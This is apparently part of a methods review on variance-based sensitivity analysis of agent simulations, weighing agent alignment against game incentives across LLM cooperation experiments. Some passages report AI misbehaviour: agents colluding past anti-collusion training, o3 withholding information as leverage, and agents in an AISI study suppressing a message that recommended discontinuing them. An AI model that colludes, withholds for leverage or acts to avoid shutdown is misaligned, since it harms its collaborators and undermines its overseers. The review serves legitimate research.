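The donation game provides a check, with α and r both from 0 to 1. Suppose one row of A has α = 0.7 and r = 0.4, and the same row of B has α = 0.2 and r = 0.9. The agent in A helps. Replacing only its α with the value from B gives α = 0.2 and r = 0.4, so the agent refuses, and the squared difference is 1. For a given r, two random values of α fall on opposite sides of r with probability 2r(1 − r), which averages 1/3 over all values of r. Half of that is 1/6, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives alignment a total effect of 2/3. That matches alignment's own share of 1/3 plus the interaction's 1/3. The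 game's total effect is also 2/3, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

With N = 1,000, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.03, but it is larger when outcomes rarely change. For the nearly faithful agents, only about 33 of the 1,000 swaps of α would change the decision, so the standard error would be about 0.06 on a total effect of 0.35.

### Random simulators

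The procedure assumes that the same settings always give the same outcome. If each agent in the donation game instead makes the opposite move by mistake 10% of the time, these mistakes account for 0.09 of the variance of 0.25, or 36%. If every run uses new random numbers, two runs can differ even when the swapped factor does nothing. An irrelevant factor, such as the agent's name, would then get a total effect of 36%, and alignment's total effect would rise from 67% to 79%.

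One solution is to average several replicates of each row and analyse the mean. With ten replicates, the irrelevant factor's total effect falls to about 5%, but the six-factor design grows to 80,000 runs.

The experimenter can also analyse some other feature of the outcome's distribution. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, list the variance, a quantile and the probability of exceeding a threshold as possible targets. The variance suits the question of whether misalignment makes a group less predictable, but estimating it takes many replicates at each setting. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo Metamodeling for Variance Function Estimation*, reduce the computation needed by combining estimates from sparse and dense sets of settings.

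A third option is to treat the seed as an input with its own column. Swapping any other column then keeps the seed, while swapping the seed's column repeats the same settings with new random numbers. This brings the six-factor design to 9,000 runs. In the example, the seed's total effect is 36%. Keeping the seed works only if the two runs share their random events, and runs with language-model agents stop sharing them once the agents' prompts differ. The experimenter can still measure the noise from the 1,000 repeated runs and remove it from the other estimates. For alignment, (0.79 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) recovers 0.67.

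### Cheaper routes

Morris screening starts from a random setting and changes one factor at a time by a fixed step, so a path through all k factors takes k + 1 runs. Each change in the outcome, divided by the step, is an elementary effect. Over many paths, the average size of a factor's elementary effects, μ*, measures how much the factor matters, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how much its effect varies across settings.

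In the donation game with a step of 0.5, raising α changes the decision half the time, so the elementary effects are 0 or 2, and μ* and σ are both 1. Such a large σ suggests an interaction or a curved response, but it doesn't show which, or which other factor is involved. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, write that this method ignores interactions. That slightly overstates the problem, since the method detects interactions but doesn't identify them.

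Noise is a bigger problem, because if repeated runs have a standard deviation of 30 points, an irrelevant factor will appear to change the outcome by an average of 34 points at each step. Morris screening is useful for discarding factors if each point is an average of several runs, but it is too crude to compare alignment with the game.

A surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's outcome from its settings. The experimenter fits it to perhaps a thousand real runs, then makes the N(k + 2) runs on the surrogate, where they take almost no computing time. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main kinds. Polynomials are the simplest. Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression, predicts from nearby runs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Neural networks and random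 forests can fit more complicated patterns, but neural networks typically need a lot of training data. Norton and colleagues warn that polynomials and kriging often assume smooth behaviour and can fail at tipping points.

If the surrogate for the donation game is a flat surface, the best fit is 0.5 + α − r, which explains two-thirds of the variance. This surface correctly estimates the share due to each factor alone, but it contains no interaction, so it misses the remaining third. Adding the usual interaction term, α × r, doesn't help, because its best-fitting coefficient is exactly zero. An analyst could conclude that alignment and the game don't interact when they interact strongly. A surrogate's total effects are worth reporting only if the surrogate also predicts new runs well.

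Researchers can also estimate variance shares from existing runs. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, sort the runs into bins by the value of one factor, average the variance within the bins, divide by the total variance and subtract the result from 1 to get that factor's share. The same runs can be used for every factor, so adding factors requires no more runs.

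The choice of bins affects the estimate. In the donation game, alignment's true variance share is 33%, but the estimate averages 25% with two equal bins and 32% with five. More bins reduce this bias but leave fewer runs in each. Portone and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of runs, the standard choice, can cause significant bias even in large samples. They estimate only variance shares, because estimating total effects from existing data takes far more runs.

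| Method, with six factors | Runs before replicates | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sweeps, 11 values each | 66 | Invisible |
| Morris screening, 20 paths | 140 | Detected but not identified |
| Swapped columns, N = 1,000 | 8,000 | Included in each total effect |
| Full factorial, five levels each | 15,625 | Estimated separately |

### Correlated and conditional factors

All these shares assume that the factors vary independently, which may not hold in real systems. For example, owners in harsh markets may accept less faithful agents. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two normally distributed factors with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. Each factor's variance share is then 80%, because knowing one factor also tells you a lot about the other. The total effect of each is only 20%, because little variation in the outcome is left once the other factor is fixed. These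 results are hard to interpret because a factor's total effect should include its variance share, and so should be at least as large.

Shapley effects always add up to 100%. If we learn the factors' values one at a time, each factor explains an additional share of the variance. A factor's Shapley effect is that additional share, averaged over all possible orders. With two factors, this equals the average of the factor's variance share and its total effect, so each factor in the example gets 50%. In the donation game with independent factors, alignment and the game also get 50% each, with the interaction split equally between them.

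Shapley effects can be positive for a factor that has no influence on the outcome. If the outcome depends only on the game, and alignment has a correlation of 0.6 with the game, then alignment's variance share is 36% and its total effect is zero. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 18%. That may fairly describe how informative alignment is in that market, but changing alignment would not change the outcome. Shapley effects are therefore better reserved for describing real populations with measured correlations.

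Some factors exist only under certain settings of others. The size of a fine, for example, has no meaning in a game without punishment. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a farming simulation with up to 14 settings. One setting is how many times the farmer applies fertiliser, from zero to three, and the third dose exists only if that number is three. Giving a missing dose a default value would disguise the influence of the number of applications. The paper's method records which settings are active, measures how strongly the outcome depends on each, and corrects for how often each is active. When only one or two factors determine whether others exist, it is simpler to analyse the cases separately, such as games with and without punishment.

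### Three methods on one harvesting model

*Sensitivity analysis for agent-based models* (Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2014) introduces a simple test case for these methods. Agents on a grid harvest a resource that regrows and spreads to neighbouring squares. Living, moving and harvesting use energy, and agents reproduce when they have enough of it. The outcome is the number of agents.

In 1,000 random settings, a linear regression explained 49.6% of the variance in that number. Adding curved effects and pairwise interactions raised this to 64%. Differences between replicates of the same setting accounted for only 0.4% of the variance, so chance explains little of the remainder. The population died out in about half the runs, and a smooth function fits such abrupt changes badly. Excluding those runs raised the explained variance to 76%, but the factor values in the remaining settings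 became correlated, because the population survived only under certain combinations.

The same researchers later compared three methods on a version of this model with 15 parameters. One-at-a-time sweeps took 1,650 runs and showed that 11 parameters had a tipping point at which the population died out. Regression took 5,000 runs, and even a formula with 606 coefficients explained only 70% of the variance. The swapped-column method took 17,000 runs. It showed that more than half the variance came from interactions, but many of its estimates were imprecise, and some confidence intervals included negative shares, which are impossible. It also did not reveal the tipping points.

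They concluded that no method was sufficient alone and recommended starting with the sweeps. That is good advice for finding out what a model does, but sweeps miss interactions. To test whether alignment or the game matters more, a study should follow them with a method that varies all the factors together.

### When variance is the wrong summary

Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme runs can dominate it. In the harvesting model, 14 of 1,000 settings produced a quarter of the variance. Ranking factors by their contribution to the variance therefore largely showed which ones caused unusually large populations.

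Outcomes with two peaks cause a different problem. Suppose selfish agents always empty a lake and catch nothing in the long run, while faithful agents catch 80 fish if stocks grow slowly and 100 if they grow fast. If all four combinations are equally common, alignment explains 98% of the variance in catch and the growth rate about 1%, even though the growth rate explains all of the variance among the lakes that survive.

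It is better to analyse such outcomes in two stages, first whether the run collapsed and then the result among the runs that didn't. A surrogate can likewise use one model to predict whether a run collapses and another to predict the size of the outcome. In the harvesting model, the agents' death rate strongly affected whether the population survived but not how large a surviving population was, and the resource's growth rate had the opposite pattern. The second stage has the correlation problem that ten Broeke and colleagues met, so analysts should check which settings are correlated among the surviving runs.

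Averages can also hide a factor's effect completely. If every run of a mild game ends with 50% cooperation, while half the runs of a harsh game end at 0% and half at 100%, the average is 50% in both games. The game's variance share is then zero, even though the choice of game determines whether cooperation can collapse.

Measures based on the whole distribution avoid this. Borgonovo and colleagues use δ, which ranges from 0 to 1. It compares the distribution of outcomes over all runs with the distribution at each level of a factor, takes half the sum of the absolute differences, and averages this over the levels. Over all runs in the example, the outcome is 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. In the mild game it is always 50%, so the differences are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and half their sum is 0.5. The harsh game also gives 0.5, so δ is 0.5. A δ of zero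 occurs only if the factor has no bearing on the outcome. However, δ doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers the outcome, and it doesn't divide the outcome into parts that add up, so it complements the variance shares but doesn't replace them.

Rohr and Nardini go further and derive the types of outcome from the runs. They condense each run into a list of numbers, use a computer to group similar runs, and look at which settings produced each group. In a simulation of tumour growth with ten varied parameters, their method identified four common patterns and gave sensitivity results similar to those of the swapped-column method. The two methods needed similar numbers of settings (5,445 and 6,144), but Rohr and Nardini ran each of theirs ten times. They also varied only two parameters at a time, so they couldn't detect interactions among three or more.

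### Rules as factors

Some choices in a simulation, such as whether agents vote or follow a leader, have no numerical scale. Borgonovo and colleagues treat each such rule as a factor with named levels and cross it with a few values of every numerical parameter. In their protocol, the researcher first chooses the outcome, the goal of the analysis, the elements to vary and the method, then assigns values, and finally decides how to display the results.

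They tested this on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of organisations in which people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move around until they meet. The outcome was the share of decisions that solved a problem, which averaged about 10%. Three factors were rules about whether access to decisions was open or hierarchical, and seven were numerical. They ran all 11,664 combinations with 100 seeds each.

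The rule for problems mattered most. Borgonovo and colleagues suspected that narrow ranges for the numerical parameters might have produced this result, so they repeated the analysis with wider ranges, but the findings did not change. They also plotted a separate line for every scenario. Unlike the ranking, these plots showed that having more opportunities to decide raised the share of solved problems on average but lowered it in 26.5% of scenarios. More opportunities always helped when the rule for problems was hierarchical, but only 47% of the time when access was open.

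A study of alignment and game structure could use the same plot, with each line showing how the outcome changes as alignment fidelity increases for one combination of payoffs, rules and starting conditions. If a line slopes downward, better alignment makes the outcome worse in that game, whatever alignment's total effect is. The full design would need more than a million runs (11,664 scenarios with 100 seeds each), which is too expensive for most language-model agents.

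### Language-model agents

No known study has estimated total effects or Shapley effects for a simulation with language-model agents. In the closest recent work, an audit titled *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues changed one component of a simulation at a time in four families of models, with 30 runs per condition. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of GPT-5.2, rewriting the same strategic persona from a plain format to a descriptive one lowered cooperation from 98% to 23%. Changing how the prompt framed the game shifted cooperation by at most 19 points.

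The effect of the persona's format also depended on the opponent. For GPT-5.2, it averaged 27 points against fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Playing against a copy also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini models but reduced it for DeepSeek. A screening test that uses only fixed strategies as opponents could therefore discard a factor that matters when language models play one another. Ye and colleagues never varied the persona's format and the framing together, so their results don't show whether the two interact.

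These results are a reason to include prompt format among the factors, even in an experiment about something else. If estimating a full set of total effects takes too many runs, the experimenter can keep alignment, payoffs and starting conditions fully crossed, as in the 3,600-run design, and draw the persona format, game framing and memory length at random for each run. The binning method can then estimate the variance shares of these secondary settings from the same runs. The random draws add noise to every cell, but the main comparison no longer depends on one arbitrary prompt.

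## What experiments varying both agents and incentives have found

No experiment from 2026 yet appears to cross several degrees of alignment with several sizes of payoff. The closest ones vary both the rules and the model, prompt or training method, or vary the number of misaligned agents across different games. A few report enough averages to calculate the share of variance each factor explains.

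### Four models in a conflict game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but gave no numbers. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. Each of the other treatments changed one rule by adding a third agent, telling the agents there were exactly ten periods, or letting them exchange public messages. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods in every treatment. Each model played 20 games per treatment, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, calculated from the pooled results.

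| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Across the 16 cells, the choice of model explains 45% of the variance, the rules 34% and their interaction 21%. The model's modest lead over the rules depends on which models and rules we include.

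| Cells included | Model | Rules | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Without Sonnet | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| Without the known end | 74% | 18% | 7% |

Removing one peaceful model makes the rules four times as important as the model, and removing one harsh rule does the reverse.

The third agent raised the war rate in every model, by 5 to 30 percentage points, but part of that increase comes simply from having more agents that might attack. GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate of 75% is what we would expect if each agent independently attacked half the time. That assumption fits the baseline well, predicting about 26 games in which both agents attacked, compared with the actual 27. Three such agents would start a war in 87.5% of games without behaving any differently, which accounts for 12.5 of the model's 20 extra points. GPT-5 and Gemini rose by only one and two games before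 reaching 100%. Sonnet is the exception. Its agents never attacked at baseline, so adding another agent that behaved the same way would not have caused any wars. Its six wars in 20 games suggest that the third agent changed its behaviour.

The prompt in Chupilkin's design ranks the outcomes but doesn't give payoff sizes. The design also doesn't measure the models' objectives, so its model factor combines capability, training and everything else that differs between the four models.

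### When the rules decide

The best evidence for the structural view comes from telling agents when the game would end. Sonnet never went to war in the baseline but always did once it had this information. Only the agents' information changed, yet the differences between models disappeared. Of the 80 wars in this condition, 60 began in the first period. In their written reasoning, agents often worked backwards from period ten and concluded that they should attack immediately.

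But this rule may work only on agents that can follow the argument. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with open Qwen 2.5 models and made the final round explicit. Even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still contributed its usual amount in that round at every sampling temperature but one. Teo notes that more capable models have defected in the last round of other finite games. The effect of a known end is therefore not fully agent-agnostic, in Critch's sense.

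*Alignment Tipping Process* comes closer to varying alignment itself. The researchers used two training methods to discourage Qwen3-8B from colluding, then put groups of eight agents through three rounds of seven coordination games. Collusion was rewarded if enough agents joined in, with the threshold set at 2, 4, 6 or 8. When the threshold was 2 or 4, early successes encouraged other agents to collude, and collusion rose until it overrode the training. The design crosses actual alignment training with a graded game parameter, but the training varied in method rather than degree, so the experiment can't show whether stronger training would have kept the agents from colluding.

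### When agents differ under the same rules

The case for disposition is strongest where the rules give agents no reason to misbehave. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested such a setting. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. In donation-game terms, the cost-benefit ratio r was zero, so any agent with an altruism weight α above zero should have helped.

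Eight models, run five times each, completed between 6% and 79% of the tasks that a simple cooperative program completed. More capable models did not do reliably better. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. If the program makes all the requests, failures should come from agents not sending what others need. If it sends everything requested, failures should come from agents not asking properly or not submitting finished tasks. In a separate test, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value. The table gives each result as a percentage of the cooperative program's output. The last column converts the published relative gains to the same scale.

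| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Sending automated | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

The evidence that o3 was unwilling to share information is good. It did almost perfectly when the program sent the information, and 39% of its private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4. The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the baseline. Automating the requests should have removed one source of failure, but o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%, and GPT-5 mini's fell by half. The automation must have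 changed something else, perhaps by sending the agents too many messages.

The small bonus nearly tripled o3's output, a gain of 32 points, so a structuralist can argue that payment overcame its bad disposition. If each piece is worth a quarter of a $10,000 task, the bonus lowers r from 0 to −0.4, so even a mildly spiteful agent should share. But o3 still missed half of the possible output, and the bonus did little for the models that already cooperated. Spelling out the procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit finished tasks at once) raised output by an average of 15 points without changing payoffs, slightly more than the bonus's 12. The experiment tested only one bonus size, so the results don't show how much each model needed to be paid.

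Models also differ widely when cooperating lowers their payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, which crosses two games with four descriptions, two fixed opponents, and the presence or absence of a minimum payoff needed to survive. One description is neutral, and in the others defecting means breaking a contract, violating users' privacy or polluting. The paper tested nine models, with five seeds in each of the 32 combinations.

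Cooperation averaged 17% under the neutral description and 41% under the moral ones. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0% to 8%. Every model cooperated less when its survival was at risk.

Backmann and colleagues also estimated how much each factor mattered. They fitted a prediction model to each language model's results, shuffled one factor at a time, and recorded how much worse the predictions became. They concluded that the type of game was consistently important. But they entered the three moral descriptions as separate factors, which split their importance across three scores. The sum of those scores is higher than the score for game type for two of the four language models reported in detail.

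| Model | Game type | Moral descriptions combined | Opponent | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 21% | 37% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 39% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 57% | 15% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 42% | 9% | −3% |

The sums are rough, because shuffling all three descriptions together could give a different figure. The ranking means little for Llama, because the factors predicted only 26% of the variation in its behaviour.

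Game type is also a poor stand-in for incentives here. The prisoner's dilemma allowed only two moves, while the public goods game allowed partial contributions, and nobody varied the size of the payoffs within either game. The privacy scenario shows why the exact payoffs matter. If one company violates privacy, it gets 75% of the users instead of half, leaving its rival with 25%. The combined total doesn't change, so an agent that values its rival's profit equally with its own (α = 1) gains nothing by cooperating with a company that respects privacy. The violation harms users, but the payoffs don't include their interests. Most models cooperated least in this scenario.

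All these comparisons swap one company's model for another's. Teo's factorial experiment holds the model family constant and compares base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. It tests both types in every combination of six model sizes, five sampling temperatures, two levels of numerical precision and three descriptions of the game, for a total of 360 conditions with 24 groups of four agents in each.

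Instruction tuning had by far the largest effect on first-round contributions. Tuned models gave about 24 percentage points more of their endowment than base models. Teo's regression explains 50% of the variance, and instruction tuning accounts for nearly all of that. This result is the cleanest evidence that training alone can change how an agent plays, although base models may not understand that they are being asked to play a game, so the difference may partly reflect comprehension. Describing the game as cooperative or competitive had no significant average effect, but competitive wording lowered contributions in larger models and raised them in smaller ones. The experiment did not vary the payoffs.

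*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also reports that cooperation levels differ markedly when different models play on the same network of 625 agents with identical incentives.

### When changes work only in combination

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, crossed identity with information about payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 climate-policy scenarios. The four conditions varied whether each agent received a description of its role's motives and whether it saw the full payoff table. In 12 scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the polluting or passive option. Each of four small open models ran five times in every scenario and condition, for a total of 4,240 games.

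In those 12 scenarios, the share of games that reached the polluting equilibrium was:

| Model | Identity, payoffs hidden | Identity, payoffs shown | No identity, payoffs hidden | No identity, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 90% |
| Qwen 7B | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 65% |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

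An experiment that started from the first column and changed one factor at a time would suggest that neither identity nor payoff information mattered, yet changing both shifted the outcome by up to 90 points. For Qwen 32B, identity, payoff information and their interaction each explain a third of the variance. The title's claim that identity overrides incentives therefore holds only in the half of the table where agents have an identity description. In the other half, payoff information accounted for the entire difference in outcomes.

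The Qwen agents were probably not simply following the payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to choose the green option. Showing Qwen 32B the payoff table in those scenarios, without identities, cut its success from 96% to 17%. Agents that used the table to maximise their payoffs should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Perhaps the table made the model more inclined to choose polluting or passive moves, even when those moves didn't increase its payoff.

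The outcome is also hard to reach, because all four agents have to make the equilibrium move. If each does so 90% of the time independently, the group succeeds in 66% of games, and if each does so half the time, it succeeds in only 6%. Llama could therefore score zero even if several of its agents followed their incentives. Even agents without identity descriptions kept labels such as "Activist", which suggest how to behave. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gives another reason for caution about identity. It kept the structure of a decision the same and changed the story around it, and the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the assigned persona.

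Teo also found an interaction. In a separate test, the largest tuned model contributed 9 to 17 percentage points more of its endowment when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Smaller tuned models and base models of every size contributed about the same either way.

### Varying how many agents are misaligned

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to crossing degrees of alignment with game structure in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, had the same model turn each strategy into code, and collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. They then mixed collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, with 200 random draws for each mix.

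The three games were a public goods game with a doubled pool, a collective-risk game in which everyone gains if at least half contribute, and a shared resource that shrinks if players take too much. The damage selfish agents do should depend heavily on the game. Suppose collective agents always cooperate and selfish agents never do. For groups of 256, welfare would then be as follows, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total for each game) to 100% (the best).

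| Selfish share | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 25% | 75% | 87% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 14% |
| 75% | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Replacing half the collective agents with selfish ones halves welfare in the first game, raises it to the maximum in the second and nearly eliminates it in the third. In the collective-risk game, contributions beyond the threshold achieve nothing, so free riders do no harm until too few agents contribute to reach it. The real strategies respond to what others did, so they may not follow these curves, but no single figure could describe the effect of misalignment in all three games.

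In the actual experiment, welfare differed substantially between models. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of peers with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare ended up low. The payoffs determined which dispositions survived, much as in Chassang's farming economy.

The payoff settings within each game stayed fixed, although group size changed the incentives indirectly. In the public goods game, an agent needs an α of 0.33 to contribute in a group of four, but 0.50 in a group of 256. The agents' attitudes were set only through prompts, and nobody placed them on a scale of fidelity.

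Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in stag hunts, varying the number of corrupted agents, the group size and the number of players needed for success. A corrupted agent made its choice normally, but the program then reversed it, both in the public record and in the game. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, raising the corrupted share from 20% to 80% cut success from 97% to 12%. If the agents' original choices in those games had counted instead, success would have fallen only to 78%.

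So most of the collapse came directly from the reversed moves, and much less came from agents responding to what they saw. Researchers who add misaligned agents should report these two effects separately, because better communication might fix the agents' responses but not the reversed moves. Liu and colleagues kept payoffs fixed and did not test groups of three or five without corruption.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* is a rare study that compares the effects of agents and rules in the same units. Without "anchor" agents that always gave everything, the other players' contributions fell by about 3 percentage points of their wealth per round. Making one player in ten an anchor offset the fall by 2.9 points per round, about as much as making contributions public, which offset it by 3.1. Two anchors offset the fall by 4.3 points, so contributions rose. Earlier exposure to anchors made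 no significant difference in a final one-shot game with strangers, so the effect didn't last.

### The effects side by side

The next table compares the experiments with enough published averages to calculate both effects. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average, in percentage points of that experiment's outcome.

| Experiment | Factors compared | Gap between agents | Gap between settings | Agents' share | Settings' share | Interaction |
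|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Four models, four sets of rules | 64 | 58 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Eight models, with or without bonus | 73 | 12 | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Backmann and colleagues | Nine models, neutral or moral description | 51 | 25 | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Manoranjan and Gaikwad | Qwen 32B with or without identity, payoffs hidden or shown | 45 | 45 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

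Agents matter more than settings in three of these experiments and equally in the fourth, but this is weak evidence that alignment matters more than incentives. Nobody measured the models' objectives, and some of the difference between models reflects competence, as with GPT-4.1 mini in the helping experiment. The changes in setting were also mild, since only the bonus changed a payoff, and a moral description is arguably closer to a change in the agent's objective than in its incentives. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* also found that most of the variance came from the model and its interaction with payoff scale, but that experiment changed only the unit of payoff.

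Having more levels also tends to widen a factor's gap. If nine models and two settings came from equally varied populations, the expected gap between the highest and lowest models would still be about 2.6 times the expected gap between the two settings.

None of these experiments varied the starting state as a separate factor. De Marzo and colleagues did, but they gave their agents no payoffs. Fauchard and colleagues changed one player's objective but kept the rules of the game fixed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* crosses a numerical score with the size of the benefit from cooperation, which is the design the missing experiment needs. However, the score given to each agent describes how similar its partner is and does not change the agent's own objective.

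## How far results from toy environments carry over

Even a full factorial experiment on alignment, payoffs and starting conditions would show only what happens in the environment where it ran. These environments are toys, with a handful of agents, a few possible moves, and payoffs that exist only in a prompt or a program. How much of a result holds outside them depends on what the experimenter claims.

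### Possibility, direction and share

One well-controlled example is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. De Marzo and colleagues found that copies of a model can converge on an opinion that each copy tends to reject on its own. This result refutes the claim that a group always inherits its members' leanings, even if no real system resembles the simulation.

A claim about direction, such as that better alignment raises welfare, holds only if the effect has the same sign in all the models, prompts and games the claim covers. The effect would have the opposite sign in the collective-risk game described earlier, where replacing half the cooperators with free riders raises welfare.

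To claim that alignment accounts for a certain share of the variance, the experimenter also needs to know the size of each effect, the range of each factor in the real system, and how much variation comes from other causes. In the earlier linear model, equal slopes and ranges give alignment and the game half the variance each. If alignment's slope is half as large in the real system, its share falls to 20%. If the games there also vary twice as widely, it falls to 6%. Better alignment improves the outcome in all three cases, so an experiment can be right about the direction of the effect even when its estimate of the share is far off.

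*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment from the UK AI Security Institute, shows the same contrast. It varied 12 factors across 11 workplace scenarios and 23 models, in 628,653 runs. Each run had a single agent, and the experiment measured whether it did something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the agent. In 92% of the cases where giving the agent a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, had a clear effect, it increased such behaviour. But the share of explained variation due to "strategic" factors, such as goals and threats, differed by model, mostly ranging from 30% to 70%. The direction of the effect was also much less consistent for human oversight.

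### Small changes to the prompt

A robustness audit checks whether a result survives changes that should not matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reported one, and their October audit, discussed earlier, extended it. Both audits used fixed payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and presented the strategic persona as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table.

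The table shows the largest shift in cooperation, in percentage points, that Ye and colleagues found in October when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks shifts that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9* | 9 |
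| Display of past moves | 6 | 3* | 14* | 1* |

Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. That is the largest gap these payoffs allow, since defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. The same instruction therefore produced an agent that almost always defected when given the table and almost always cooperated when given the prose. If an experimenter described faithful agents in prose and selfish ones in a table, formatting alone could create an apparent effect of alignment.

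Some changes in agents' behavior are easy to miss. In a simulated social network of 100 agents run on GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action (posting, reposting, replying or staying silent) 99.7% of the time when their personas were written as prose instead of bullet points. But they chose the same target only 55% of the time, and they engaged with the opposing camp more often when the personas were in prose.

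The settings that mattered in that network also differed between the two audits. For GPT-5.2, showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber in May, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In October these results were reversed. A single audit therefore can't establish which settings are safe to ignore.

Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" for each claim, on which researchers state the claim, the changes they will test, and, in advance, what would count as the claim holding up. Researchers then report the results and narrow the claim to fit them. A claim that fails when the payoffs change may still hold within a stated range of payoffs, because payoffs are a real feature of the situation. If it fails when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, it depends on the implementation. A claim about policy needs more checks than an exploratory one, and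 a claim about language-model agents in general needs tests on several model families.

### Comparison with human data

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 small open models with people in five kinds of experiment, using 9,115 runs. In a public goods game, people typically start by contributing about half their points and end at about 15%. Eight of the 11 models with enough data started close to the human level, but none ended close to it. Seven of the 11 increased their contributions over the game, three did not change, and only one declined. Contributions from a simple scripted agent that cooperates when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

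This mismatch is a serious problem for researchers who use agents as substitutes for people, but it matters less here because the systems of interest are themselves AI agents. It still shows that a simulation can match its target in the first round and be wrong by the tenth. A rule can also have opposite effects on people and AI agents. The option to punish free riders usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models tested, by as much as 53% of the endowment. A platform therefore can't assume that a rule that works on people will also work on AI agents.

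Bin Tareaf also changed one detail of the set-up at a time. Changes to the content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to how the same information was presented had a significant effect in only 8 of 71. That is probably an undercount, because each changed setting had ten runs and the correction for multiple tests was strict. Some of these effects were large. For example, listing the two moves in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B.

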